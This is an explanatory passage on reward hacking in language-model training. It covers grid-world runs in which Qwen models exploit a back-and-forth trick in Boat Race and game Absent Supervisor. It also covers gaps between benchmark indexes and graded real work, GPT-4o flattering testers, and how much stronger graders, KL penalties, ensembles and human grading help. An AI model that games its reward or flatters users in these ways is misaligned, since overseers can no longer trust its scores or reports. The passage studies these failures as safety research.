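The first two rows are hard to interpret because the prompts did not state the goal or explain the rewards. In Boat Race, telling a large Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. The results after training are stronger evidence, because before training the Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both rewards and showed no such gap.

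Boat Race also shows that an exploit need not be the best way to earn the proxy reward. Completing laps would have earned an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what the trained models got. The models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never tried a full lap, so reinforcement learning could not reinforce full laps. Finer credit assignment and prompts that encouraged exploration did not help in Absent Supervisor, and a modest entropy bonus did not help in either world. All these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two worlds stopped before training had settled.

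### Level on the benchmarks, apart at work

A benchmark score is also a proxy when people use it to measure usefulness. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and separately gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that results on the index and on these tasks can diverge because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

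*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of the index. When staff graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, no model met it, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

A month earlier, the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had tied on the same kind of work at 65 per cent each. Their index scores were also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics and trailed by three points in software engineering. The single index therefore didn't show a difference that would matter to many users.

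None of this shows that either company's training exploited a faulty reward. Epoch's tasks differ from the benchmarks in prompts, length and graders, and changing any of these can change the ranking. The ranking also differs on other work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. The 17 points measure how far the index can be from one employer's idea of good work.

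### How much the remedies help

Better scoring has the clearest measured benefit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders of medical and scientific answers. The weaker model agreed with a panel of reference judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the stronger one 92 per cent. The table adds two comparisons from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and each row has its own scale.

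| Change | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader for rubrics | 0.293 | 0.316 |
| Verifier with 30 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, for code | 0.704 | 0.871 |
| Repairing wrongly rejected answers, in mathematics | 51.8 | 54.5 |

In the first row, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then got worse, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at its last checkpoint. Early stopping at step 200 would have kept the first policy's 0.293 but could not have reached the other policy's 0.316. Even with the stronger grader, the reference panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the points newly awarded during training, though this share did not grow.

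Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Training ended at a lower divergence with the penalty, but the gold score at any given divergence was no higher. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. In the grid worlds, stopping early would have helped little, because the models found the shortcuts almost immediately.

The theoretical case for limiting optimisation is stronger for very capable agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, where rewards depend only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which this policy is disastrous by the intended reward unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, an ignorant or random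 agent is safe, and an agent of limited ability can be useful. The theorem does not specify how limited a real system's ability would need to be.

Combining reward models helps only with errors that they don't share. Suppose a bad answer should score 0, but one of five reward models gives it 1. The average is 0.2, so an ordinary answer worth 0.6 still wins. If all five make the mistake, the average is 1 and the bad answer wins. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models n grows, the result approaches that of training on their average score, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If the average score is biased, the bias remains. They did not test this, but earlier experiments found the same pattern. Real judges share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together carry about as much information as two independent votes. Nine independent judges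 would cut random error to a third of a single judge's, but two would cut it only to about 70 per cent.

Separate human evaluation can reveal when the proxy value and the intended value have diverged, although it doesn't improve the reward. When overrated outputs grow from 1 to 10 per cent in the example at the start, the proxy value rises but the intended value drops by 0.054. If people correctly grade 200 outputs from each version, the drop is about four times its standard error, so they would almost certainly notice it. A developer can therefore use a few hundred careful grades to decide when to stop, but can't decide this from the proxy value alone.

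Human grading catches a flaw only if the graders can recognise it. People who judge a reply on the spot may miss that it is flattering them, as the early testers of GPT-4o mostly did. Grading also works less well each time the developer acts on the grades. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best human score out of 50 is partly selecting for the graders' mistakes, and has to measure that checkpoint again with new prompts and different graders.
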